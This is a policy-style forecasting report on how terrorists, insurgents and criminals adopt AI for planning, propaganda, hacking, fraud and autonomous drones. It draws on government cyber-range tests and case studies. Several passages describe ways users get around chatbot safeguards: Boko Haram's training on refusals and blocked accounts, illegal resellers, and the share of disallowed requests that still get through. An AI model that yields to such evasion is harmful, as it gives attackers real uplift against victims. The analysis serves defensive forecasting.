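The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, published Daniel Byman and V.S. Subrahmanian's brief *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* in July 2026. Byman and Subrahmanian argue that terrorist groups are usually cautious about new methods because they are short of resources and under constant pressure. A new type of bomb that doesn't explode wastes scarce time and money and embarrasses the group. A mistake can also expose a network or make it lose a safe haven. Even successful experiments take testing and collaboration, which give intelligence services more chances to notice.

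Existing methods also work well enough. Guns and several types of bomb accounted for more than 80 percent of terrorist attacks in the last decade. Before spending money on a complex AI system, a group has to compare it with weapons it already knows how to use. Most groups lack elite engineers who could get the best out of a frontier technology, and many are too divided to organize a long project. Byman and Subrahmanian expect terrorists to rely on commercial and open-source tools, and the effects to build up gradually.

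They add that many attacks fail because of stress, inexperience, poor security or bad logistics rather than a lack of information, and a chatbot can't supply nerve or trust. In their words, AI "does not replace organizational infrastructure". They expect it to modestly increase the competence of lower-level actors.

Clara Broekaert and Colin Clarke criticize terrorism research for habitually assuming that violent groups adopt every new technology quickly and with disastrous results. They say earlier assessments of virtual and augmented reality didn't account for how the Islamic State actually adopts technology. They note that written instructions don't supply tacit knowledge. In discussions on the Islamic State's main chat server, they found people proposing operational uses of AI more often than demonstrating them. They conclude that AI has so far made existing practices faster and easier,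 and that it only moderately increases the severity of the more likely threats.

This argument is strong for attack methods but weaker for advice, because a group can consult a chatbot without giving up its preferred weapons. Nearly everything Juelich's interviewees described was an attempt to get better results from guns, bombs and raids. An analyst can therefore use a group's conservatism to predict what it will probably use AI for, but conservatism is a poor reason to expect the group not to use AI at all. Trying a chatbot also takes far fewer resources than developing a weapon, although acting on a wrong answer can be just as deadly.

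Public evidence may understate adoption too. Klepper's *Making nightmares into reality* (December 2025) described militant groups as experimenting with AI even if they weren't sure exactly what to do with it. By then, if Juelich's interviewees are right, Boko Haram had had AI units for about a year. Broekaert and Clarke themselves warn that the small number of documented cases reflects how little outsiders can see.

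Estimates of how much AI helps these groups differ less than the tone of the debate suggests. Bacon thinks AI is making some established groups 5 or 10 percent better, perhaps 20 percent, at particular activities. Juelich agrees that most of the gains so far are in efficiency, but she thinks they can add up until a group solves a problem that had defeated it. Her example is ISWAP's armed drones. The group had long experimented, searched the internet and received foreign help, and interviewees said that specific answers from AI finally allowed it to succeed.

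### Islamic State and al-Qaeda policies

An organization's declared attitude to AI may be a poor guide to how fast it will adopt it. In Asia Times, Sara Harmouch of George Washington University compared the two main jihadist movements and found that their attitudes to AI follow their styles of war. The Islamic State wanted a caliphate that it could hold and display immediately, so it rewards quick, visible results, and its networks treat AI mainly as a tool to master now. Al-Qaeda expects to win by outlasting its enemies over decades. Some of its supporters use AI in the same practical ways but also ask whether technology can decide a war at all. In 2025 the pro-al-Qaeda Anaziat Foundation published six consecutive installments of Arabic translations of Western strategic writing on that question.

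Islamic State Khorasan, the movement's branch in Afghanistan and Pakistan, made the clearest policy statement. In June 2025 its English-language magazine called AI literacy a personal religious duty for every Muslim. The publisher soon withdrew that label, reportedly after other jihadists ridiculed it, but left the practical guidance in place. Broekaert and Clarke found the magazine's understanding of AI shallow. Some of its suggestions were banal, such as using a chatbot to suggest ideas for a modest fashion business.

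These differences in outlook don't seem to have had much effect on when the groups took up AI. In August 2023, a pro-Islamic State technology outlet published advice on using ChatGPT safely. ADF Magazine reports that in February 2024, a media group associated with al-Qaeda announced an AI workshop. Networks linked to al-Qaeda were also circulating images that were probably AI-generated as early as 2023.

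Official approval also tends to come after use. Broekaert and Clarke observe that Islamic State supporters usually try a technology before the organization approves it. The magazine's endorsement came about two years after foreign trainers reportedly began teaching ISWAP's commanders. An analyst who waited for official approval would have been far too late, so published policy deserves less weight than evidence of training or paid accounts.

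### AI in the plots of 2025

Lone attackers and small cells have much less organizational capital than an insurgency, but some have also used AI. Broekaert and Webber, in *AI Use in Terrorist Plots and Attacks Surges in 2025* (2025), compiled a database of cases in which people used AI tools to plan violence and describe "a notable rise" during the year. The tools helped plotters learn about methods, picture the planned attack and refine their tactics through conversation. DW lists cases in the United States, Canada, Israel, Finland, France and Austria, and India has had at least one too.

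The cases have little in common beyond the use of AI. The Algemeiner's *AI Apps Like ChatGPT Have Created 'New Era of Terrorism,' Study Reveals* (2025) includes the attacker who used AI-enabled smart glasses and killed 14 people in New Orleans on January 1. In April, police in Vienna arrested an 18-year-old who had discussed violent fantasies and explosives with ChatGPT, but investigators found no imminent plot. Baumgartner's *AI at the Centre* (2025) describes a 16-year-old who stabbed three classmates in Pirkkala, Finland, in May. DW reports that ChatGPT had helped him write his manifesto. In November, a car bomb in Delhi killed 11 people. Indian investigators alleged that the cell behind it had an engineer who researched explosives with YouTube and ChatGPT.

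ISD's *The 2025 Annual Review of Plots and Attacks Across the US* (2026) counted 74 attacks and disrupted plots in the United States, and Europol's *EU TE SAT 2026* (2026) recorded 45 terrorist attacks in the European Union. Press accounts name two or three American cases that involved AI, about 3 or 4 percent of the American total, and one each in Finland, France and Austria, about 7 percent of the European total. These percentages are rough minimums, because the lists define their cases differently, Europol may not count a school stabbing as terrorism, and security agencies often don't reveal what they found on a suspect's phone.

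A rising count of attacks and plots involving AI would not by itself show that AI is making attackers more capable. Most European attacks and plots involve lone actors or small cells, and young plotters who already use chatbots for everyday tasks such as homework will also use them for plotting. Investigators have also learned to look for chat logs. Comparing similar plotters who did and didn't use AI would be more informative, because it could show whether the users got further before they failed or the police stopped them. Rueben Dass of the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore told DW that he expects many more attacks to involve AI, but doubts that AI will make them more successful.

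### Does AI require organizational capital or replace it?

AI could weaken the link Horowitz drew between organizational capital and adoption by supplying some of the expertise a group would otherwise have to recruit or learn from an ally.

| Evidence | If AI requires organizational capital | If AI replaces it | Found so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gains most from the same model | Groups with staff and trainers | Groups and individuals without them | The most detailed reports of gains come from a well-connected insurgency |
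| Need for human experts | Stays high | Falls | Boko Haram needed trainers to start, then consulted experts less often |
| Lone plotters | Use AI more but succeed no more often | Carry out more ambitious or more successful attacks | More use, with no good evidence on success |
| New groups | Develop at the usual pace | Reach difficult capabilities years earlier | No clear case |
| Loss of a group's AI specialists | Sets the group back badly | Matters little | No clear case |

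The Boko Haram study contains evidence for both. Two factions with plenty of fighters still needed foreign trainers and special units to use software that schoolchildren use without help, and they still felt short of expertise. In that respect, AI looks like an innovation that requires organizational capital. But Juelich also reported that when fighters captured unfamiliar weapons, commanders used to have to contact experts elsewhere in the network and wait for a reply or a visit. Now they ask a model, which for this task has replaced one of the most valuable things an alliance used to provide.

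Some of the organization that Boko Haram built had little to do with the difficulty of using AI. It set access rules because it mistrusted its own fighters. Much of the training concerned refusals and blocked accounts, because the providers' safeguards had made a simple tool harder to use. A group that could download a capable model that refused nothing would need less of that training, but it would need someone who could run the model.

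Lone plotters are a better test of whether AI can replace an organization, because they don't have one. The Islamic State used to assign "virtual planners", operatives who coached attackers over the internet. Dass thinks lone actors have partly moved to chatbots for that support. Talking to other people helps terrorists plan but also helps the police find them, and Broekaert and Clarke suggest that chatbots could ease this old problem. Chatbots offer only partial protection, since the Vienna suspect's chats became evidence against him.

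But advice is only part of what an organization provides. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) argues that AI appears to be lowering the knowledge barrier to catastrophic terrorism, but that success still depends on material and organizational barriers. It also predicts that armed conflicts will increase the danger by producing more people with operational experience, which would hardly matter if AI replaced organization entirely.

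The evidence suggests that AI replaces some of the expertise a group needs but very little else. It can answer questions at any hour, explain mistakes and suggest what to try next, but it can't make fighters obey, keep a secret among 20 people or give anyone hands-on practice. Horowitz's theory still applies, but an analyst has to apply it separately to using the chatbot and to carrying out the project it advises on. Using a chatbot takes little organizational capital, while a drone program or coordinated raid still takes a good deal, though perhaps less than before.

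I would break a capability into steps and mark the ones that a model can complete or explain well enough for the people involved. The adoption delay then depends on the slowest remaining step. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a group needs six months to learn a design, then three to obtain parts, then 12 to train a team. If AI cuts the first step to one month, the total falls from 21 months to 16. A person who needs to complete only the first step would finish in one month instead of six.

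New groups could prove this reading wrong. Bacon points out that most of the groups studied so far are mature and already had ways of doing things. She wants to see whether organizations "born in the AI era" will develop faster. If several new groups without experienced allies or members quickly learned what took older groups years, that would be strong evidence for replacement.

### Propaganda and planning advice

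Propaganda is the easiest use of AI to forecast because it is cheap and fits work that armed groups and their supporters already do. Broekaert and Clarke first saw Islamic State supporters using generated images around 2023. After the attack on a Moscow concert hall in March 2024, a supporter circulated a video bulletin with an artificial newsreader. Some supporters objected to tools trained on unbelievers' data, and later videos blurred the newsreader's face, apparently to respect a religious prohibition on depicting living beings. The objections changed the videos but didn't stop supporters from making them. A fair estimate is that supporters adopt such tools within a year, and almost any group with internet access can now produce this material.

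How much a group gains from AI depends on what it could already do. Bacon describes al-Shabaab's media operation as well run, with output in four main languages, and says it didn't necessarily need AI. Islamic State Khorasan, which is trying to reach new audiences, has more use for machine translation. Broekaert and Clarke found little evidence that AI-generated propaganda has increased audiences, recruitment or violence. The likely reason, according to CSIS, is that extremist messages compete for attention in a crowded environment and most people who see them reject them.

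AI planning advice is also already available to non-state actors. For one person with a few questions, the delay is close to zero wherever safeguards fail. For an insurgency that wants the same advice to reach commanders reliably, the best available estimate is Boko Haram's one to two years. Adam Hadley, the director of Tech Against Terrorism, told DW that a determined person will eventually find most of the information anyway, but that models make the search faster, easier and more complete. People who would once have given up for lack of time or ability can now get further, though they still have to carry out the plan, and inexperienced attackers often fail at that stage.

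## Forecasting AI-assisted hacking and fraud

In hacking, the adoption delay can be very short because a model can do much of the attack itself, including steps at which an inexperienced attacker would normally fail, whereas a chatbot that gives planning advice leaves people to carry out the attack. Hacking also has the best data for a forecast, because government testers have measured both what closed models can do and how far open-weight models trail them.

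### From a weak test network to a hardened one

In April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Claude Mythos Preview on its simulated company network, which requires 32 steps in sequence. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. The network was small and weakly defended, with nobody guarding it. The model faced no penalty for setting off alarms, and the testers gave it network access at the start. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, vulnerable company systems by itself once it had access, but couldn't say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

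Mythos Preview also failed to complete a second range, which simulates an industrial plant, because it got stuck in the plant's office systems. A later version completed that range and finished the company network in six of ten attempts, according to The Decoder.

The institute then spent five months building a harder network, called Zero Energy, with the American security firm SpecterOps. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. Unlike the earlier ranges, Zero Energy had no weak path planted for models to find. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on December 1, gives the results for three OpenAI models. The times and costs below come from Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

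| Model | Runs that solved Zero Energy | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | None | None |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve runs. The sample is small, but this result would be unlikely if the model's true success rate on this network were below about 78 percent. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that his team had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer".

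*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes several ways in which the conditions were easier than those a criminal would face. The models ran with their safeguards off. Zero Energy had automated protection on its machines, but no person or AI system responded to alerts. The institute had turned off some built-in Windows protections that didn't work well in the simulation, and the machines lacked the latest security updates. A configuration error also gave the models more initial access than the institute had intended, which let them skip a stage meant to slow them down.

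Zero Energy was also smaller than most real networks and had no cloud services, employees or old equipment. Some of these differences would make a real network easier to attack, since old equipment and careless employees are common weaknesses. The institute added that a larger budget, better supporting software or a human guiding the model could improve the results.

Irregular, a private tester, was more cautious about GPT-6 Astra. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems but could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. OpenAI rates a model's hacking ability as "Critical" if, among other things, it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. The British institute said its results supported that rating for both Astra models. The two testers evidently set different standards for "hardened".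 Their disagreement matters little for a forecast about criminals, because most victims are far from fully hardened.

### When open-weight models will catch up

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November 2026. The lag of 4 to 7 months that the institute measured for hacking gives a window for open-weight equivalents:

**November 2026 + 4 to 7 months = March to June 2027**

One suitable test that could prove this forecast wrong is whether an open-weight model solves Zero Energy, or a cyber range of similar difficulty, in most of its runs under the same conditions.

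There are good reasons to expect a later date, because open-weight models lag further behind on long tasks such as Zero Energy. Moonshot's Kimi K3 is the best recent example. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin on cyber exploits* reports that it finished the institute's older company network once in ten attempts, less than four months after Mythos Preview was announced. Ten attempts are too few to distinguish one success from Mythos Preview's three, so the average number of steps is a better guide. Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps, about the same as Claude Opus 4.6, which was more than five months older. A first success can therefore come well before an open-weight model is as reliable as the closed model it seems to have matched.

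The lag may also lengthen after a sudden jump. AISI called the gains of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in April some of the largest it had observed. Experts disagree about how sudden the gains were. Meserole (2026) told a congressional subcommittee in *The AI Security Landscape* that the gains were in line with a long trend. In early 2025, researchers had forecast that the best score on a software engineering test would reach 87 percent in early 2026. The leading models scored around 80 percent at the start of 2026, and Mythos Preview later scored 93 percent.

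But fixing software is a different skill from attacking it. Meserole also heads the Frontier Model Forum, which the leading AI companies fund. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) looked at hacking directly and put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend in developing exploits. The evidence for a jump is stronger, at least for exploits. If the Astra models made another jump, the lag measured on earlier models could be too short.

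Safeguards on closed models could also slow the followers. Some developers train their models on the outputs of stronger ones, a practice called distillation. The Decoder suggests that Kimi K3 did much better on general tests than on hacking because Anthropic's safeguards block advanced hacking requests, which left few hacking answers to copy. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get around hacking safeguards, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. If The Decoder's explanation is right, Astra's hacking skills will be harder to copy than its other abilities.

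Other evidence supports an earlier date. GPT-6 Astra, released before GPT-6.2 Astra, also solved the range, although it took longer. If matching the older model is enough, the window should start from its release. A developer that concentrates on hacking can also catch up quickly, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3. K-News' *DeepSeek почти сравнялась с секретной моделью OpenAI в тестах на кибервзлом* (November 2026) reported that a DeepSeek model came only slightly behind a specialized, restricted-access OpenAI hacking model in tests by the evaluation company Vals. Those tests come from one company and don't show that DeepSeek's model could handle a network like Zero Energy.

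A skilled criminal could also match Astra's results with an open-weight model that would fail the test alone, by helping it when it gets stuck. Theft of Astra's weights would bring the date forward further.

On balance, the reasons for delay look somewhat stronger because they apply specifically to long attacks. A reasonable estimate is a 10 percent chance before mid-March 2027, 50 percent between then and mid-June, and 40 percent later. These figures are a judgment, and a single unusually good release could overturn them.

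Cost should not add delay, because a run as long as GPT-6.2 Astra's median run would cost $370 to $740 at the rental prices given earlier for the largest open-weight models.

### What criminals have done so far

AI companies can see some criminal use because it passes through their services. In an August 2025 threat report, Anthropic described a criminal who used its programming tool in a data theft and extortion campaign against at least 17 organizations, including healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies. Some demands exceeded $500,000. The report also described a seller in Britain who offered ransomware, which locks files until the victim pays, for $400 to $1,200 a package. Anthropic judged that the seller could not have built working ransomware without its model.

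The second case is the clearer example of uplift, because someone who apparently lacked the skill still got a product to market. The first shows that one operation could threaten many victims, but it doesn't show how many the same criminal could have reached without AI, or whether anyone paid the $500,000 demanded. Both cases come from a company describing misuse that it caught on its own service, so they exclude criminals who went undetected or who ran open-weight models.

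In June 2026, Meserole told Congress that relatively unsophisticated criminals were profiting from AI-assisted hacking, including by selling ransomware. That month, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, classified a year of malicious AI use that Anthropic had investigated. They concluded that the patterns challenge the usual practice of judging how dangerous attackers are by their technical sophistication or range of techniques. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* reaches a similar conclusion from tests. Lack of skill may therefore no longer be a good reason to dismiss a gang as a threat.

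AI also changes which victims are worth attacking. An attempt makes financial sense when:

**chance that the victim pays × payment > cost of the attempt**

If a small clinic would pay $20,000 and each attempt takes $2,000 of a skilled hacker's time (both figures are invented), the hacker needs one victim in ten to pay to break even. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost of $168, one in about 120 is enough. That median comes from a test on an unguarded network. Real attempts would cost more, as would collecting and laundering the money. Still, the calculation supports Meserole's warning about small operators in water, energy, healthcare and local government, which skilled attackers may once have ignored because they weren't worth the effort.

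The official British account of the trend changed during the autumn. In September, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that software makers were issuing fixes at record rates but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. On November 3, *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) described much the same position. Three weeks later, the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*).

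These statements are compatible if attackers were using AI for attacks they would have made anyway, so that AI-assisted attacks grew faster than the total. Victims also take time to discover and report an attack. The NCSC said that the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses by combining existing software, written to help companies test their own defenses, with cheap open-weight models or access from illegal resellers. The timing suggests that GLM-5.3, whose weights came out at the end of August, may have contributed to the rise, but the agency did not attribute it to any one model. The agency also did not separate attacks by criminals from attacks by governments.

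That separation matters because a government's use of AI is no evidence that the capability has reached non-state actors. Meserole lists operations linked to China, Iran, Russia and North Korea apart from the criminal cases. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) cites an espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in late 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. It also cites suspected Chinese operations against an Asian country's government in August 2026. A forecaster should leave all of these out of the count. North Korea is hard to classify because its operatives steal money as criminals do but have a state's training and protection.

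### Fraud

The AI capability needed for fraud has already reached non-state actors, so there is no arrival date to forecast. Open-weight models long ago passed the fixed level of ability needed to write a convincing message in good English, and the next frontier model will change little.

Fred Heiding and colleagues reported in 2024 on an experiment with 101 people. Emails that an AI system had researched and written by itself led 54 percent of recipients to click on a link. Emails by human experts did equally well, and generic ones reached 12 percent, but the AI system could produce tailored messages with far less labor than the experts. A click is only the start of a fraud, and the experiment didn't measure how much money such messages would bring in.

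Known cases suggest that fraudsters buy AI as a ready-made service. Anthropic's August 2025 report described a chat program for romance scammers that ran partly on Anthropic's model and had more than 10,000 monthly users. It helped them write emotionally convincing messages in languages they spoke poorly. The number of victims is unknown. Fraud using AI-generated video has caused a few very large losses. In early 2024, a Hong Kong employee of the engineering firm Arup transferred about $25 million after a video call with deepfakes of colleagues.

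Nobody can reliably estimate how much fraud involves AI, because victims rarely know who or what wrote a message. A more useful question is which parts of a fraud still need people. Criminals must still find accounts to receive the money and move it before a bank freezes it, and language models help less with these steps than with writing messages. These steps probably limit the growth of fraud more than access to better models does.

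### Why criminal businesses should come before insurgents

Adoption-capacity theory predicts that criminal businesses will take up AI-assisted hacking first because it requires little change from them. A ransomware gang already breaks into networks, negotiates with victims and launders payments, and AI makes one part of that work cheaper. Because the gang defines its job as making money, few members have reason to defend the old method.

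An insurgency would have to build most of this from nothing. It would need reliable internet access, members who understand networks, and a use for whatever they break into. Its commanders have usually earned their standing by fighting. A group that controls territory and has revenue could hire outside hackers, but it would have to trust them.

The cases fit the predicted order for hacking, but not for AI use in general. Criminals were using AI for extortion by mid-2025, while the former members of Boko Haram described no hacking campaign, even though both factions had AI units. But Boko Haram was already using chatbots regularly in 2024, before the extortion case that Anthropic reported.

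The evidence can't show that organization is the reason. Criminals also have a much stronger motive to hack than insurgents do, because hacking makes money and an insurgency's enemies may have few computer systems worth attacking. AI companies and cyber agencies look for intrusions, and they would probably notice a ransomware gang before an insurgent group quietly reading an army's email.

The forecast for each kind of group adds an adoption delay to the March to June window. A delay of one to three months is reasonable for criminals who already use AI hacking tools, because they can put a new model into their existing software. For insurgents, the best available figure is Boko Haram's delay of one to two years. That figure is for planning advice, which is easier to adopt than tools for hacking or fraud, so the dates in the last row of the table are probably too early.

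| Event | Forecast |
|---|---|
| An open-weight model matches GPT-6.2 Astra at hacking | March to June 2027 |
| Experienced criminal businesses use such a model routinely | April to September 2027 |
| A well-connected insurgency uses one routinely | March 2028 to June 2029, if it tries |

Criminals could get these capabilities sooner by buying access to closed models from illegal resellers, if they can get around Astra's safeguards. In OpenAI's own tests, the safeguards still let through 8.5 percent of disallowed requests. But OpenAI applies stricter limits and wider monitoring to accounts it considers high-risk, so this route should work better for small pieces of an attack than for a whole one.

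NCSC's *Cyber chief* gives an official forecast of AI-powered attacks on Britain's critical infrastructure within two years, or by late 2028. Governments could also carry out such attacks, so the forecast can't be used to estimate when criminals or insurgents will have the capability.

### What defenders can do with the time

The months before open-weight models catch up help defenders only if they get strong models first. Anthropic shared Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, part of an effort worth more than $100 million to secure critical software. OpenAI runs a similar program, Trusted Access for Cyber. Both let selected security teams look for flaws while most attackers are still using weaker models.

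Software makers have been fixing flaws much faster. By November 2026, large technology companies were fixing hundreds in a single update, and the developers of Linux, the operating system that runs most of the internet's servers, had fixed more than a thousand in a month. Defenders can also search their own systems for flaws. In a two-week trial, AISI used frontier models to examine a test copy of its research platform, and found and fixed several real problems, including one that would have let an intruder impersonate other users. Open-weight models help defenders too. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's models broke in during a test that summer.

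A software patch protects users only after they install it, and publishing one can help attackers, as GLM-5.3's Firefox exploits showed. Cleaning up only part of an intrusion may also make the next one cheaper. RAND observed one AI model save time and money by building on what a different model had already done to a target.

Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, argues that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can. One likely reason is that mistakes hurt defenders more. An attacker whose model crashes a machine loses a few dollars and perhaps one victim, but a hospital whose defensive model shuts down the wrong machine may have to cancel operations. Defenders therefore want a person to approve each change, which slows them down.

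Defenders can watch their own networks, an advantage the British tests leave out. Suppose, for illustration, that a security team has a 10 percent chance each hour of noticing an intruder and throwing it out. An attack that takes 42.6 hours, GPT-6 Astra's median, would then go unnoticed about 1 percent of the time. That rises to about 20 percent at GPT-6.2 Astra's median of 15.4 hours, and to 57 percent at the speed of its fastest run. At the median times, the newer model would succeed about twenty times as often against this hypothetical team, although both models solved the unguarded network every time they finished.

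AI models have also improved less at avoiding detection than at other skills. In Irregular's tests of individual skills, GPT-6 Astra scored 100 percent at finding and exploiting flaws, up from 85 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but only 52 percent at evasion, up from 51. That is some reassurance for a well-staffed bank, but a small clinic with nobody on duty at night is much like the test network and probably has older software.

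## Forecasting armed drones that steer and select targets with AI

Hacking with AI takes little more than a rented computer, but a group that wants to use AI in a drone also has to buy the aircraft, arm it and get it near a target. A shortage of parts or practice can therefore stop the group even when the software is free. News reports use "AI drone" and "swarm" for machines with very different abilities, and those abilities will arrive at different times.

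### Four levels of autonomy

A person steers a piloted drone all the way to its target. Many armed groups fly first-person-view (FPV) drones, whose pilots wear goggles showing the view from the drone's camera. With terminal guidance, a pilot still picks the target, but software steers the drone to it for the last seconds of flight, even if jamming cuts the radio link. A self-targeting drone searches an area and chooses what to attack. In a swarm, many drones share information and divide tasks without a person coordinating them.

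| Level | What it takes | What civilian markets already sell |
|---|---|---|
| Piloted | An aircraft, a video link and a pilot with a few weeks of practice | Camera and racing drones |
| Terminal guidance | A small onboard computer and software that follows an object in video | Camera drones that follow a cyclist or a car |
| Self-targeting | A vision model trained on pictures of the intended targets, navigation without a pilot, and testing for false alarms | Small computers and general vision models, but few pictures of military targets |
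| Swarm | Reliable links between drones, software that assigns tasks, and many aircraft to test and lose | Light-show fleets, which fly routes planned in advance |

States have used the first three in combat. By late 2024, thousands of Ukrainian drones were flying themselves into targets, according to *On the Horizon*, an article from West Point's Combating Terrorism Center. When 117 Ukrainian drones struck Russian airbases on June 1, 2025, terminal guidance kept them on target after jamming cut off their pilots, according to *Terrorists are adapting to new drone technology. Australia must follow* (The Strategist, 2025).

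The evidence on self-targeting is newer. *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled 'Terminator' drones to kill Russian soldiers* (Tyson, 2026) reports a Ukrainian defense industry figure's account of a 2024 attack with ten fully autonomous drones. Russia's V2U drone finds and selects targets with no link to an operator, and by mid-2025 Ukrainian intelligence estimated that Russia was launching 30 to 50 a day. *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, 2026) describes a Swedish drone that chose its target within an area a human had marked on a map.

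Swarms are still rare. In early 2025, *On the Horizon* found none in Ukraine that met the definition. Ukrainian units instead flew "stacks", in which people coordinated drones layered at different heights. One company's software let a single operator control up to seven drones. That May, seven Russian V2U drones reportedly broke off a planned mission, formed a holding pattern by themselves and coordinated attacks on a column of vehicles and civilians. If the account is accurate, Russia has come close to a small swarm.

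### How far armed drones have spread

The Institute for Economics & Peace's *Global Peace Index 2026* counts 565 armed groups that carried out at least one drone attack between 2018 and 2025, using data from ACLED, an organization that records political violence around the world. The count includes national militaries and criminal networks as well as insurgents and terrorists, according to Vision of Humanity's *Terror groups are using Frontier AI to improve their tactical planning*, from the same institute.

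Most of the 565 seem to be non-state groups. ACLED's *What's driving conflict today* counted 469 non-state groups that had used drones in attacks over five years, 58 of them for the first time in 2025. If the two counts use the same definitions, non-state groups are more than four-fifths of the total. But both counts include a group from its first use, so a militia that dropped one grenade counts as much as the Ukrainian army.

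The number of strikes is even less useful for judging non-state groups. Recorded strikes rose from 364 in 2018 to more than 42,000 in 2025, but roughly four in five strikes since 2018 were part of the war between Russia and Ukraine.

Drone attacks elsewhere are far fewer but increasing quickly. The Guardian reports that ACLED recorded 38 in Colombia in 2024 and 149 in 2025, while the country's defense ministry counted 61 and 333. African insurgents carried out nearly 60 in 2025, almost three times as many as in 2024, according to ADF Magazine. More than half were by the Azawad Liberation Front and Jama'at Nusrat al-Islam wal-Muslimin, an al-Qaeda affiliate based in Mali.

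ISWAP, one of the two Boko Haram factions, was late to adopt armed drones. In late October 2025 it used them in four simultaneous attacks on Nigerian army positions, according to *Drone Terror Rising* (Solano, 2026). The attackers killed five soldiers and burned a base, but the army drove them back and killed 50 of them. OODA Loop's *How off-the-shelf drones are changing jihadist warfare in West Africa* reports that several armed drones and a ground force attacked another base in Borno state on January 29, 2026.

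The Guardian's *Jihadist violence in Nigeria and DRC rose sharply last year* (2026) reports that ACLED recorded 16 drone incidents involving ISWAP between 2014 and March 2026. Ten were attacks and the other six were scouting missions. The BBC's *How off-the-shelf drones are changing jihadist warfare in West Africa* reports that all ten attacks have happened since 2024, in Nigeria and its neighbors. ISWAP carried out 92 attacks of all kinds in 2025, so even if all ten drone attacks happened that year, they made up only about one in nine. The group mostly uses drones to support raids it would probably have attempted anyway.

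### Whether any non-state group has used AI guidance

No public evidence confirms that a non-state group has used AI to steer a drone or choose its target. Hezbollah, the Iran-backed Lebanese movement, has one of the most advanced non-state drone programs, and human pilots fly its first-person-view (FPV) drones. The Institute for the Study of War's *Hezbollah's Pivot to FPV Drones Requires Israeli Overmatch* (2026) found that these drones caused most Israeli military deaths in Lebanon between the April ceasefire and mid-June 2026. Hezbollah scouted for a target and a commander approved the strike before a pilot launched the attack drone. In the attacks that observers called swarms, operators sent three or more drones at slightly staggered times.

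Hezbollah has gained the main benefit of terminal guidance without using any AI. Most of its recent strikes used drones that trail a fiber-optic cable, which carries the video and the pilot's commands, so there is no radio signal to jam. The pilot can see the target until the last seconds before impact, as C4ISRNET's *Frustrating Israel, fiber-optic killer drone technology has arrived in southern Lebanon* (2026) explains.

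Long-range drones can also look more intelligent than they are. The Houthis in Yemen have Iranian Shahed drones, which can fly hundreds of kilometers without a pilot. The Shahed-136 follows a route to coordinates entered before launch, and it can't look for a target or follow one that moves.

Claims that terrorists already have AI-guided drones need careful checking. The Diálogo Américas website's version of *Drone Terror Rising* opens with a summary, labeled as AI-generated, that says terrorist groups increasingly use autonomous AI-powered drones. The summary names no group, date or incident. A UN Security Council (2026) report noted growing concern about terrorists' "increasing proficiency in using artificial intelligence", but that phrase could refer to chatbots or propaganda.

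A first use could still have gone unnoticed. Video of a strike seldom shows whether a pilot or software was steering at the end, and analysts had to examine recovered V2U drones to confirm what they could do. A group could also have received drones with terminal guidance from a state and not disclosed it.

### The argument that advanced drones are hard to adopt

Andrea and Mauro Gilli argued in *The Diffusion of Drone Warfare* (2016) that military hardware does not spread as easily as scholars had assumed. In their view, a country needs industry that can design and build advanced drones, an organization with experience using them, and infrastructure, such as communications, to support them in flight. In *Are We Really Entering the Age of Drone Warfare?*, they gave the example of armed forces that could not operate more than two Global Hawks, large American surveillance drones, at the same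 time.

The Diplomat's *Why Concerns Over Drone Proliferation Are Overblown* (2016) argued that the drones of the time were easy to counter, since rifle shots and off-the-shelf software could defeat most of them. It concluded that drone strikes would not spread widely or redistribute military power. By that reasoning, if wealthy states struggled, an insurgency should have had no chance.

Manufacturing is mostly no longer an obstacle for short-range drones because civilian manufacturers have done the difficult work. In 2024 the Ukrainian army was buying FPV drones for a few hundred dollars each. *The use of uncrewed aerial systems by non-State armed groups* (Estrada Bata and Morais Figueiredo, 2026) describes how armed groups in Myanmar adopted drones rapidly by using commercial parts, openly available knowledge and improvised workshops, and by learning from one another through informal networks.

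Ukraine's June 2025 attack on the airbases did billions of dollars in damage, and *Moving Targets*, another article from the Combating Terrorism Center, points out that the underlying hardware and software are available to anyone. The argument about countermeasures is also weaker now, because fiber-optic cables and terminal guidance both defeat ordinary jamming.

But a government planned that attack, and its drone program has what Gilli and Gilli said a successful user would need. Ukraine has more than 500 drone manufacturers, a state agency that funds new designs, and software that sends a target's position from a drone to an artillery crew within moments. A militia would not get any of these by buying the same parts.

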